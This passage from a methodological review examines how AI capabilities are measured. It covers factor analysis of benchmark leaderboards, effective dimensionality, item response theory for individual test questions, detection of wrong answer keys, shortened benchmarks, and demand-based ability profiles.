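| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Parallel analysis |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2, one of them general | Theory, then fit |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | 3 | Prediction of other tasks |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis |
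| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | Kaiser's rule |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | 2 | Prediction of hidden scores |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 1 | Parallel analysis |

These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because even parallel analysis depends on sample size. With 12 benchmarks and 96 AI systems, a first eigenvalue has to exceed 1.79 to stand out from random scores. With 4,395 systems, it would have to exceed only about 1.1, so a large study can detect weak factors that a small one can't. Finding one factor in a small sample means that the data could not establish a second.

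### Is the general factor just size?

In almost every study, the first factor dominates. Kearns suspected that it measures an AI system's size (its number of parameters) rather than an ability. He used scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of puzzles such as counting objects, recognising sarcasm and following a chain of swaps.

In an ordinary factor model with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. Size explained 47% of the differences between systems on this factor, so the factor is partly a proxy for size. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may come from differences in the amount and quality of training data, which the number of parameters doesn't capture.

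Kearns then built a "structured" model in which a system's size influences its factors and scores follow a logistic curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. The change of curve was enough to remove the dominant factor, since a model with the logistic curve but without size gave shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns nevertheless concludes that including size exposed the general factor as illusory. An even split also can't rule out a general ability, because rotation can turn one general factor and one difference into two equally important factors.

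The fit statistics are also mixed. Of the two logistic models, the one without size fits better in absolute terms, with a misfit (chi-squared) of 1,547 against 2,127. The structured model is harder to fit well because it must also reproduce the covariance between size and each of the 19 subtasks, with only five extra parameters. On AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters, the structured model is better by about 3,300 points. But it also uses each system's size, so we would expect a higher likelihood. The gain confirms that size helps to predict scores, but not that the five factors are real abilities.

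Kearns also ran a harder test, predicting scores on subtasks that the model had not seen. He withheld one subtask at a time and estimated the factors from the other 18. He then used the lower-scoring 80% of systems to learn how the withheld subtask depends on the factors, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but about 70% of its total advantage came from one subtask about ordering events in time. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). A more sensitive test that pairs the two methods' errors on each subtask gives p = 0.18, which is still weak evidence.

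### Release dates and a test by prediction

Companies often don't publish the size of their leading AI systems, so Zhu looked at release dates instead. He used a July 2026 leaderboard on which 96 configurations, each an AI system at one setting of its reasoning effort, had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, and the second was 0.91, well below the threshold of 1.57 based on random scores.

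Although parallel analysis supported only one factor, Zhu also fitted three to see how they would behave. The first carried 74.5% of the common variance, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between systems on it. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% range for this drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the data barely determine how much of the general factor is a trend over time. Removing the trend also removes real differences in capability, because newer systems are better.

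Zhu focused mainly on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers or carrying out tasks on a computer's command line. Leaderboards list them separately, which makes sense only if they add information the other benchmarks don't provide. He withheld each in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% range excludes zero.

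The second and third factors can improve a forecast even though they failed parallel analysis. To pass, a factor must be large enough to stand out from chance in 96 configurations, but a much smaller factor can still make predictions more accurate. The improvement was not specific to paid work, since three factors also predicted seven of the other eight benchmarks better than the plain average did. It did depend on the prediction method. The average did better with decision trees, which were less accurate overall. These results are some evidence that AI systems differ in more than one way, though a company choosing between them would lose little by using the average.

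### One number for every benchmark

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses a single dimension by design. Its Epoch Capabilities Index applies a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed to compare AI systems that have not taken the same tests. The expected score follows the logistic curve for ability minus difficulty, with a slope added:

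score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Ho and colleagues fitted a model that gives each system one capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. They used 1,324 scores of 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. The model has 255 parameters, but two are set by convention. One sets the zero point, which is arbitrary in any measurement model based on ability minus difficulty. The other sets the unit, which is arbitrary because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues set both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

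Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything an AI system can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the remaining errors are systematic. Anthropic's recent Claude systems tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini systems tend to show the reverse. A second factor would produce this kind of pattern. Ho and colleagues call the pattern weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

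The single scale also rests on little information about the hardest benchmarks, because most systems score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high. This matters little for ranking current systems but more for forecasting when a system will pass such a benchmark.

### Effective dimensionality

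Some researchers avoid choosing a number of factors and calculate the effective dimensionality, a summary of how evenly the variance is spread over the components:

effective dimensionality = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

The result is 1 if one component has all the variance, and k if k components share it equally. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) calculated it for 22 benchmarks and collections of benchmarks. For the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, across 4,576 AI systems, it was 1.7, which the paper describes as roughly two axes of measurement.

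An effective dimensionality of 1.7 doesn't require a second ability, because the measure reflects errors as well as abilities. The first component has 75.6% of the variance. If the remaining 24.4% is spread evenly over the other five components, the effective dimensionality is 1/(0.756² + 5 × 0.0488²) = 1.7. One ability that affects all six benchmarks equally, together with independent errors, would produce this pattern.

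Sha and Zhao warn that effective dimensionality should be used to screen for redundant benchmarks, not to count abilities, especially when the data are passes and fails. For example, suppose 100 items all measure the same ability, and any two have an underlying correlation of 0.5. The effective dimensionality is 3.9. If an analyst sees only whether each system passed, and half of the systems pass each item, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the effective dimensionality rises to 8.3, although there is still only one ability. In the real data, correcting for this inflation roughly halved the values. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had the widest spread and a raw value of 29 in one version, but only eight or nine of its dimensions were stronger than those in randomly shuffled data.

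### Why the answer depends on which AI systems are included

In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) found that effective dimensionality rises when the analysis includes only the better half of the AI systems. Wang interprets this as more dimensions becoming visible. But systems in a narrower group also differ less in general ability, while the errors stay the same size, so the correlations between benchmarks fall, which would also raise effective dimensionality. The same effect made subscores less reliable among leading systems.

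It is possible to check how much of the increase this effect explains. Suppose there is only one ability and every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r. The effective dimensionality is then p/(1 + (p − 1)r²). Wang's value of 2.11 for 295 systems on 12 benchmarks corresponds to a correlation of 0.65. If scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the half with the higher averages lowers the correlation to 0.39 and raises the effective dimensionality to 4.5. The last column gives this prediction for each of Wang's three leaderboards:

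| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | All systems | Better half | Better half, if there is only one ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM, version 2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| Open LLM, both versions | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 5.2 |

In two cases the real value is below the prediction, and in the third the prediction lies within Wang's 95% range of 4.15 to 5.20. The leading systems may well differ in several abilities, but the rise in effective dimensionality is not evidence that they do. The LiveBench figure is based on only 19 systems, and random scores for 19 systems on seven benchmarks would give about 5.1 by Sha and Zhao's formula.

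The choice of systems can even reverse a correlation between benchmarks. Across all 4,576 systems on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.50 between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. In a selected group of 188 systems, it was −0.64. Their explanation is that larger systems do better on both benchmarks, which hides a trade-off among systems of similar size. An analyst would infer a shared ability from the full table but a trade-off from the smaller one. The number of dimensions therefore depends on both the benchmarks and the AI systems, and researchers should recalculate it when either changes.

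### Can more items settle a close ranking?

Wang claims that, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, adding more items to the same benchmarks could never settle the order of two AI systems less than 21.2 standardised units apart. The top two are only 0.17 units apart.

The claim is false if the ranking is by average score on those benchmarks. Suppose two systems pass about 70% of items and truly differ by one percentage point. With 1,000 items each, the standard error of the difference is 2 points, so the order is uncertain. With about 16,000 items each, the 95% range is one point either way, so a one-point gap begins to be detectable. Adding more items can make the order as certain as required.

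Wang means a ranking by overall capability, including abilities that the benchmarks don't test. He is right that more of the same items won't help with that, for the same reason that 10,000 more two-skill items would not separate the two skills. This follows from the definition of an untested ability. Wang uses geometry to show how large the problem is, but his argument doesn't establish its size.

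Wang represents each system's capabilities as a convex body, a solid shape without dents or holes, and each benchmark as a measurement of the body's width in one direction. No number of widths fully determines the shape, and he estimates how far apart two shapes with the same widths could be. His formula is 2Rω, where R is the radius of a ball containing all the systems and ω is the largest angle between any direction and the nearest benchmark's direction. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, R is 5.05 and ω is 2.10 radians, which gives 21.2.

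These values are impossible under Wang's definitions. Two points in a ball of radius 5.05 can't be more than 10.1 apart, so a limit of 21.2 would make even the best and worst systems on the leaderboard indistinguishable. Under his definition, the angle ω also can't exceed 1.57 radians, or 90 degrees. The figures for the other two leaderboards have the same faults, with limits of 27.6 and 16.1 where the largest possible distances are 14.6 and 8.6.

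Even with correct arithmetic, the blind spot within the tested abilities would depend on treating capabilities as a shape. A shape has a width in infinitely many directions, so a finite set of benchmarks can never determine it. Factor analysis instead treats a system's capabilities as a point, with one coordinate for each of, say, five abilities, and each benchmark score as a weighted sum of those coordinates. Five sufficiently different benchmarks with known weights then determine the point, and adding items to each makes the estimate as precise as necessary. Wang's data fit this model fairly well. Across all systems, five components accounted for between 80% and 98% of the variation in each of his 12 benchmarks.

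Wang's more useful evidence comes from a test that doesn't depend on the geometry. He split the 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times, and in 92% of the splits the two sets had different leaders. On average, nearly three of the top five systems differed between the sets. Some of this is chance, since many of the 148 systems have similar scores, but it still shows how much first place depends on which benchmarks a leaderboard includes. Wang sensibly advises adding different benchmarks, or reporting groups of similar systems instead of exact ranks.

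### Few factors can come from many abilities

A single dominant factor can appear even when AI systems have no single underlying ability. Krakauer mentions this objection, which the psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised in 1916 to the same inference about people. Suppose there are 100 independent abilities and each benchmark draws on a random 60 of them. Any two benchmarks will share about 36 abilities, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.6. With 12 such benchmarks, the first component will have about 63% of the variance, and no other component will come near it. Factor analysis would report one general factor, although none of the 100 abilities is general.

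Separate abilities can also improve together. Among schoolchildren of different ages, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, so a factor analysis would combine them into one factor. Developers who train a larger AI system on more data usually improve its mathematics, programming and general knowledge at the same time. A leaderboard of such systems can't show whether these are one ability or three that the same training improves.

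An ability produces no factor if every system has it, every system lacks it, or no benchmark tests it, because it then creates no differences in scores. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor across ten standard benchmarks, then gave ten AI systems tests from neuropsychology. In one test, the system searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid those it has already ruled out. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when a text description accompanied the image. Some other systems scored close to zero on the harder image version. A user could not have learned of this weakness from a strong overall score.

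More scores from similar AI systems would make the estimate of the general factor more precise but would not show what the factor consists of. A developer could learn more by training two versions of the same system, one with extra programming data. If the extra data raises only the programming scores, then programming ability can improve without the other abilities, however strongly they are correlated on the leaderboard.

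## Difficulty estimates for individual test questions

Most of the leaderboard studies start from whole-benchmark scores, but testers sometimes want to know how hard each item is. Difficulty estimates can help them choose items for a shorter test, compare AI systems that answered different items, or find items with wrong answer keys. The usual method is item response theory (IRT), a family of measurement models that psychologists developed for human exams. The most common version fits individual items with the same curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks.

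Each AI system has one ability, and each item has a difficulty and a slope. The slope, called the item's discrimination, sets how sharply the item separates systems above its difficulty from those below. With a discrimination of 2, a system one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time and a system one unit below passes 12%. With a discrimination of 0.5, they pass 62% and 38% of the time, so the item separates them poorly.

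### Fifty answers per item

If 50 AI systems each answer 1,000 items, the measurement model has 50 abilities, 1,000 difficulties and 1,000 discriminations, or 2,050 parameters, two of which the analyst sets by convention. The 50,000 answers average about 24 per parameter. Each ability is estimated from 1,000 answers, but each item's difficulty and discrimination are both estimated from the same 50 passes and fails. Adding items doesn't change this, because each new item adds two parameters along with its 50 answers.

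If 50 systems have abilities with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each answers an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the standard error is 0.31 for the difficulty and 0.37 for the discrimination, even when the abilities are known exactly. The 95% range for the discrimination runs from about 0.3, which is close to useless, to 1.7, which is very good. Only about eight of the 50 systems pass an item with a difficulty of 2, and the standard error of its difficulty is 0.80. By comparison, an ability estimated from 1,000 items has a standard error of only about 0.07.

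*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) confirmed the pattern in simulations. Errors in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of systems, and errors in the abilities fell with the square root of the number of items. At that rate, a tester needs about 480 systems to estimate the difficulty of an average item with a standard error of 0.1.

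### Items that every system passes or fails

If all 50 systems pass an item, its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity, because the likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty falls. For example, if every system has an ability of 0 and the item has a discrimination of 1, the probability of 50 passes in a row is 9% at a difficulty of −3, 71% at −5, and 99.8% at −10. The tester can conclude only that systems like these probably fail the item less than 6% of the time. Similarly, if every system fails an item, its best-fitting difficulty is plus infinity.

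The discrimination can also become infinite if every system above a certain ability passes an item and every system below it fails, which can easily happen by chance when there are few systems. If the discrimination is zero, strong and weak systems pass equally often and the difficulty has no meaning.

Testing more systems of the same kind doesn't always solve this. Takayama and Shimizu analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, using results from 6,544 leaderboard entries. They estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of the 270 items in high-school mathematics, but for only 5 of the 193 in high-school government and politics. The mathematics items were hard for these systems, many of which may have been guessing. If so, the tester needs stronger systems to learn how the items differ in difficulty.

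### Repeated queries and related systems

A tester who has only 50 systems could ask each of them every item five times. How much this helps depends on how consistently a system answers. Suppose that, among systems of a certain ability, half pass a particular item 90% of the time and half pass it 10% of the time, perhaps because only some of them saw the relevant fact in training. The item's curve should pass through the average, 50%. This is how precisely different designs estimate that average:

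| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 systems, one query each | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 systems, five queries each | 250 | 6.0 points |
| 50 systems, unlimited queries | – | 5.7 points |
| 250 systems, one query each | 250 | 3.2 points |

Repeated queries average out the luck in each system's answers. In this example, however, more of the error comes from which systems the tester happened to include, and repeating the queries doesn't reduce that error.

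Closely related systems cause a similar problem, because they tend to know and miss the same things. If n systems come in families of m, and the deviations of two relatives from an item's curve have a correlation of r, the n systems are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Fifty systems in ten families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, count as about 17. The standard error of the middling item's difficulty then rises from 0.31 to 0.54.

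The same formula applies to related items. *Enough is enough*, an informal project posted on LessWrong, used it on results from about 70 AI systems on Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The average correlation between items, after allowing for ability, was only about 0.0008, but even that makes 1,000 items worth about 560 independent ones for estimating an ability. When the project estimated the correlation from 200 items, the error was about as large as the correlation itself. With a fixed set of systems, the only way to reduce this error was to add items.

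### Item estimates from 17 to 140 systems

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, tested how item estimates change with the number of systems. They gave mathematics problems to more than 80 open AI systems, many of them under two different prompts, and treated each combination as a separate system, which made 140. They chose the 100 problems that seemed most informative, fitted a standard IRT model to subsets of the systems, and measured how far the estimates were from those based on all 140:

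| Systems in the subset | Distance for discrimination | Distance for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.8 | 18.6 |
| 75 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 125 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Xu and colleagues call the estimates from 50 systems unusable. They attribute this to items that nearly every system failed and items that perfectly separated stronger systems from weaker ones. Their choice of items may have made this worse, since highly discriminating items are the most likely to separate systems perfectly.

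The figures for 100 and 125 systems are too favourable, because those systems are also among the 140 used for comparison. If the errors shrink at the usual rate, the estimates from 125 systems are about three times as far from the true values as they are from the 140-system estimates. Counting one system under two prompts as two respondents also makes the errors look somewhat smaller than they are.

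Xu and colleagues' own method adds the length of the reasoning that a system writes before its answer, much as psychologists use a person's response time. This reduced the distances to 3.9 and 2.3 with 50 systems, but with 75 systems they rose to 5.7 and 3.0, slightly worse than standard IRT. More data should not make a method worse, so the result probably depends on which systems came first in the random order. The extra measurement seems to prevent the most extreme estimates, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

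IRT can give usable estimates from even fewer systems if the analyst fits a simpler model. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 AI systems grade students' answers to science questions. Each student answer was an item, and a system passed if it gave the same grade as the experts. Because there were so many items, they left out the discriminations. They also added a penalty that pulls difficulties towards zero, which is a form of shrinkage.

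They then split the data in half at random, ten times. The systems' abilities, estimated separately from each half of the items, correlated above 0.99. The items' difficulties, estimated separately from each half of the 17 systems, correlated at 0.79, which implies a reliability of about 0.88 for all 17 together. That is high enough to sort student answers into broad groups by difficulty. The reliability may be somewhat overestimated, because related systems in opposite halves make the same mistakes.

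The penalty also determines the difficulty estimates for the easiest and hardest items. If all 17 systems have an ability of 0 and pass an item, its estimated difficulty under a penalty of this strength is about −2.0. With 50 such systems, it would be about −2.8. The estimate is finite, but as long as every tested system passes, it would be the same whether one system in a hundred would fail the item or none ever would.

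### Using answer probabilities

When an AI system answers a multiple-choice question, it sometimes reports a probability for each option. Takayama and Shimizu's method uses the probability of the correct option as a fractional score, so a system that gives that option 0.6 scores 0.6 instead of passing or failing. The method fits the same curve to these scores and to ordinary pass-or-fail results, so an analyst can include systems whose developers don't publish probabilities.

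In simulations with 100 items, adding 50 systems with probabilities to 100 pass-or-fail systems improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 pass-or-fail systems. Adding pass-or-fail systems to a group of systems with probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the method gives every observation equal weight, however noisy.

The simulations probably overstate the benefit for real systems. They assume that a system's ability determines its chance of passing each item, so systems of equal ability never have different gaps in their knowledge. In the earlier example with pass rates of 90% and 10%, an exact probability, which is as good as unlimited queries, would make 50 systems as informative as about 78, whereas the simulations suggest more than 100. Takayama and Shimizu also chose the amount of noise in the simulated probabilities without calibrating it to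 real systems.

The method also assumes that a system's probabilities and its pass rate have the same average. Takayama and Shimizu checked this with 22 systems that had probabilities on one leaderboard and passes and fails on another. The passes and fails tended to give higher ability estimates. One likely reason is that a system that always picks the likeliest option scores 1, not 0.6, when it gives the correct option a probability of 0.6. When they converted the probabilities into passes and fails in this way, the two leaderboards agreed much better on average, though not for every system and subject.

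### Finding items with wrong answer keys

An item can be faulty because its answer key is wrong, its wording is ambiguous or its grading is inconsistent. Faulty items often have low discrimination, because strong systems do no better on them than weak ones. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, compared many statistics for finding such items. In one experiment, they drew random samples of 50 systems and 200 items, 20 times for each of three benchmarks. They warn that many methods based on fitted measurement models can become unstable with samples of this size.

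Their alternative doesn't estimate any curve. It checks whether systems that pass one item also tend to pass each of the others, averages the results, and sends the items that fit in worst to a human reviewer. On the full data, they measured how often a statistic ranks a random faulty item as more suspicious than a random sound one:

| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K (school word problems) | MMLU (five subjects) |
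|---|---|---|---|
| IRT discrimination | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Hardy and colleagues' measure | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Average correlation with other items | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

An ordinary correlation does almost as well as the new measure, and both do at least as well as IRT on all three benchmarks. Ranking items for review is easier than estimating two parameters for each one.

IRT can also do this job well when the analyst restricts what it has to estimate. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong answer keys among 20,986 items, using the answers of 114 AI systems. They excluded near-duplicate systems and dropped 1,685 items on which every text-generating system gave the same answer. Their version of IRT gives each item a floor, to account for guessing, and a ceiling, which is the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong system. A low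 ceiling suggests that the key is wrong, because even the best systems don't give the keyed answer.

The full measurement model has about 80,000 parameters, including four for each item that must be estimated from 114 answers. Land and Bikel therefore estimated the systems' abilities first, using items that ranked the systems in the usual order, and then held those abilities fixed while fitting each item's parameters within set limits. Even so, the ceilings were hard to estimate. About two thirds of them ended up at almost exactly 1, and for one mislabelled item the program gave a ceiling of 0.73 from one starting point and close to 0 from another.

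Land and Bikel replaced the estimate with a choice between two ceilings, 1 and 0. They fitted each item with both and ranked items by how much better the ceiling of 0 fit. Of the top 200 items, 95% had wrong keys according to the reference labels. A much simpler rule, which counts how many of the ten best systems disagree with the key, reached 91.5%. GPT-5.4, an AI system, produced the reference labels by combining the judgments of several strong systems. The ranking also depends on strong systems' answers, so some of its agreement with the labels may come from mistakes that these systems share. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand and found clear errors, including some copied from older benchmarks.

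### Predicting a total score from a few items

Imprecise difficulty estimates for individual questions do little harm when the tester only wants a total score. If the errors in 1,000 estimates are independent and each estimate has a standard error of 0.31, their average has a standard error of about 0.01. Many researchers therefore use results from earlier AI systems to build shortened benchmarks, which predict a new system's full score from a small share of the questions.

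Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods of estimating a system's benchmark score from a few of its answers. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 AI systems. Each method could use all the answers from three quarters of the systems, but only 50 answers from each of the rest. The simplest method takes a system's pass rate on 50 random items as the estimate. If the system passes 70% of the full benchmark, this estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points.

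The best of the earlier methods, which uses IRT, reduced the average error by 30%. A simpler method reduced it by 37%. It picks 50 items at random and uses ridge regression to learn how the source systems' results on those items relate to their full scores. Trying 10,000 random selections and keeping the best raised the reduction only to 42%, so the regression mattered much more than the choice of items.

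*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) found that choosing items carefully helped more, but only with enough source systems. Its method picks items that help predict the full score without duplicating one another's information. With 30 or 50 source systems, it predicted scores on pass-or-fail benchmarks better than the IRT-based methods did. With 15, it could not reliably identify informative items, and an IRT-based method that picks a representative spread of items had smaller errors. *Learning More from Less* (2026) similarly found that with few source systems, describing each item by its average pass rate gives more reliable rankings than using every system's separate result.

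Choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination also exaggerates how well they discriminate. Suppose all 1,000 items have a true discrimination of 1, and an analyst estimates each item's discrimination from 50 systems and keeps the 50 items with the highest estimates. Those estimates will average about 1.8 by chance alone, so the shortened test will seem much more precise than it is.

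Like the large neural networks, these regressions can predict well with more coefficients than data points (for example, with 50 items and 30 source systems), as long as the new systems resemble the source systems.

### Shortened benchmarks and stronger systems

Shortened benchmarks tend to fail when a new AI system is better than the earlier ones, as new systems often are. Suppose every source system fails 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. A regression gives these items no weight because the source systems all had the same result on them. If a new system passes half of them, its full score rises by 10 points. The regression ignores any of these passes that appear in the sample, while a plain pass rate on random items counts them.

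Zhang and colleagues tested this by using weaker systems as sources to predict the strongest ones. Most of the methods then did no better than the pass rate on 50 random items. Bowyer and colleagues found a related bias in their own method, which tends to score the weakest systems too high and the strongest too low. They advise against using it for systems much better or worse than the sources, but recommend it for tasks such as tracking one system during training.

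One method in Zhang and colleagues' study did hold up better. It predicts the new system's result on every item, then corrects the average by the error it made on the sampled items:

estimate = average prediction for all items + (actual pass rate on the sample − predicted pass rate on the sample)

If the predictions average 60% over the benchmark and 58% on the sample, and the system actually passes 70% of the sample, the estimate is 60% plus the 12-point gap on the sample, or 72%. This correction includes passes on items that every earlier system failed. The method consistently beat the plain pass rate, even for systems stronger than the earlier ones, but the gains were modest and shrank as the new systems' lead grew. Without useful predictions from earlier systems, a tester who wants a standard error of 2 points for a system that passes about 70% of items still has to run it on about 500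 of them.

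## Ability profiles inferred from task demands

Item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from AI systems' results on it, so it needs results from many systems, and its estimates can change when new systems are added. Some researchers instead inspect each item and rate how much of each ability it requires, a rating called a demand level. Once the demand levels are known, a single AI system's results may be enough to estimate its abilities, because it should fail mostly on items that require more of an ability than it has.

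Suppose an agent fails to fetch a reward that has just disappeared behind a wall. It may have forgotten where the reward was, been unable to steer around the wall, or not understood that hidden objects still exist (object permanence). If the agent passes other tasks with equally hard navigation, and others that demand as much memory, the most likely remaining explanation is that it lacks object permanence. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) call this kind of reasoning triangulation in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*.

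### Two abilities from 69 tasks

A measurement layout is a measurement model that specifies which abilities each task requires and how they combine. Burden and colleagues first tried one on the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search for a reward in a simulated three-dimensional arena. They used the results of 68 agents on 69 tasks. The tasks differ in the reward's size and distance, whether it is to the left or right, and whether it starts behind the agent.

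For each agent, the layout estimates a navigation ability, a visual ability, a bias towards left or right, and a noise level for results that nothing else explains. In outline, its equations are

navigation performance = logistic(navigation ability − demands of distance and direction + effect of bias)

visual performance = logistic(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

P(success) = navigation performance × visual performance

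with a further adjustment for noise. The layout multiplies the two performances because neither ability can replace the other. Good steering is little use to an agent that can't see the reward.

This is the two-skill test with varying demands. A large reward far away is easy to see, so failures to reach it mostly indicate poor navigation. A tiny reward nearby mostly tests vision. These tasks serve the same purpose as one-skill items, although each requires both abilities.

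Separating the abilities depends on the product rule. Some abilities can replace each other, as when someone recognises a friend by face or by voice, and a layout might then add the margins between ability and demand. With equal weights, an agent with abilities of 3 and 1 has a total margin of (3 − d₁) + (1 − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the demands. An agent with abilities of 2 and 2 has the same total, 4 − d₁ − d₂, on every item, so no amount of data from one agent could separate the two abilities under this rule. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which applies measurement layouts to office work, reports a related problem: with results from only one agent, a strong ability can't be distinguished from one that merely has a large weight.

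Even with the product rule, 69 passes and fails don't determine the abilities precisely. An agent called Juohmaru, which passed 54% of the tasks, had an estimated navigation ability of 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a posterior standard deviation of 1.08. Its estimated visual ability was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the prior was uniform over these scales, its standard deviations were 1.53 and 0.55, so the 69 tasks reduced the uncertainty by about 30% for navigation and only 20% for vision. By a rough calculation, reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the scale would take about 500 similar tasks for navigation and about 900 for vision.

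A weak ability can also make another hard to estimate. An agent that rarely reaches the reward gives little evidence of whether it saw the reward. The agent sparklemotion, for example, had an estimated navigation ability of 0.40 ± 0.38, which is clearly low, but its visual ability was estimated at 0.59 ± 0.45 and could be almost anywhere on the lower two thirds of the scale.

The layout was nevertheless useful for prediction. Burden and colleagues repeatedly withheld a fifth of the tasks and predicted the results from the rest. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, these predictions were more accurate than ones based on the agent's overall pass rate.

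### Thirty agents with known profiles

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition's agents, so Burden and colleagues also split into two teams to run a test with simulated results. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on a set of object permanence tasks, which also involved ramps, platforms and pools of lava. The other team built a measurement layout and tried to recover the agents' profiles without knowing how the first team had made them.

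The second team's written descriptions were correct for about 75% of the agents. The numerical errors below are on a scale where each ability runs from 0 to 1. The last column covers the 13 agents that the first team had built using only features included in the layout:

| Ability | Typical error, all 30 agents | Typical error, 13 matching agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
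| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Handling lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Handling platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Handling ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Guessing 0.5 every time would give a typical error of 0.29 if the true abilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.5 if every ability were either absent or perfect. The layout therefore estimated memory and flat navigation fairly well, but navigation of ramps poorly. Its estimates of object permanence, the ability that the tasks were meant to measure, were accurate only for the matching agents.

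The largest mistakes came from agents that the layout could not represent. One agent had object permanence only in tasks where the reward was under a cup. The layout did not record the type of task, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and was also bad at platforms, which appeared in all the other object permanence tasks. The method was good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent, but it missed the "fraudsters", which had no object permanence but used tricks such as going to where they last saw the reward. To expose such an agent, the tester needs tasks in which the trick leads to the wrong place, because more results from the same tasks would not reveal it.

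Burden and colleagues acknowledge that estimating many parameters at once requires many tasks. They recommend estimating each ability from simpler tasks before using tasks that combine several abilities.

### Rating the demands of 16,108 items

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, applied the idea to language models on a much larger scale. Their test battery, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks. Each item is rated on 18 scales: eleven for general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, five for areas of knowledge, and two for how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

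The scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5, for a very high demand or anything beyond. With each step up, about a tenth as many people should be able to solve an item. About one person in ten should solve an item at level 2, and about one in 1,000 an item at level 4. Zhou and colleagues used this as a rule of thumb and left proper calibration to later work. The scales need that calibration. For example, they suggest that the Sally–Anne test might be at level 4 for modelling other minds. The test requires realising that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. Most children can do this by about the age of five.

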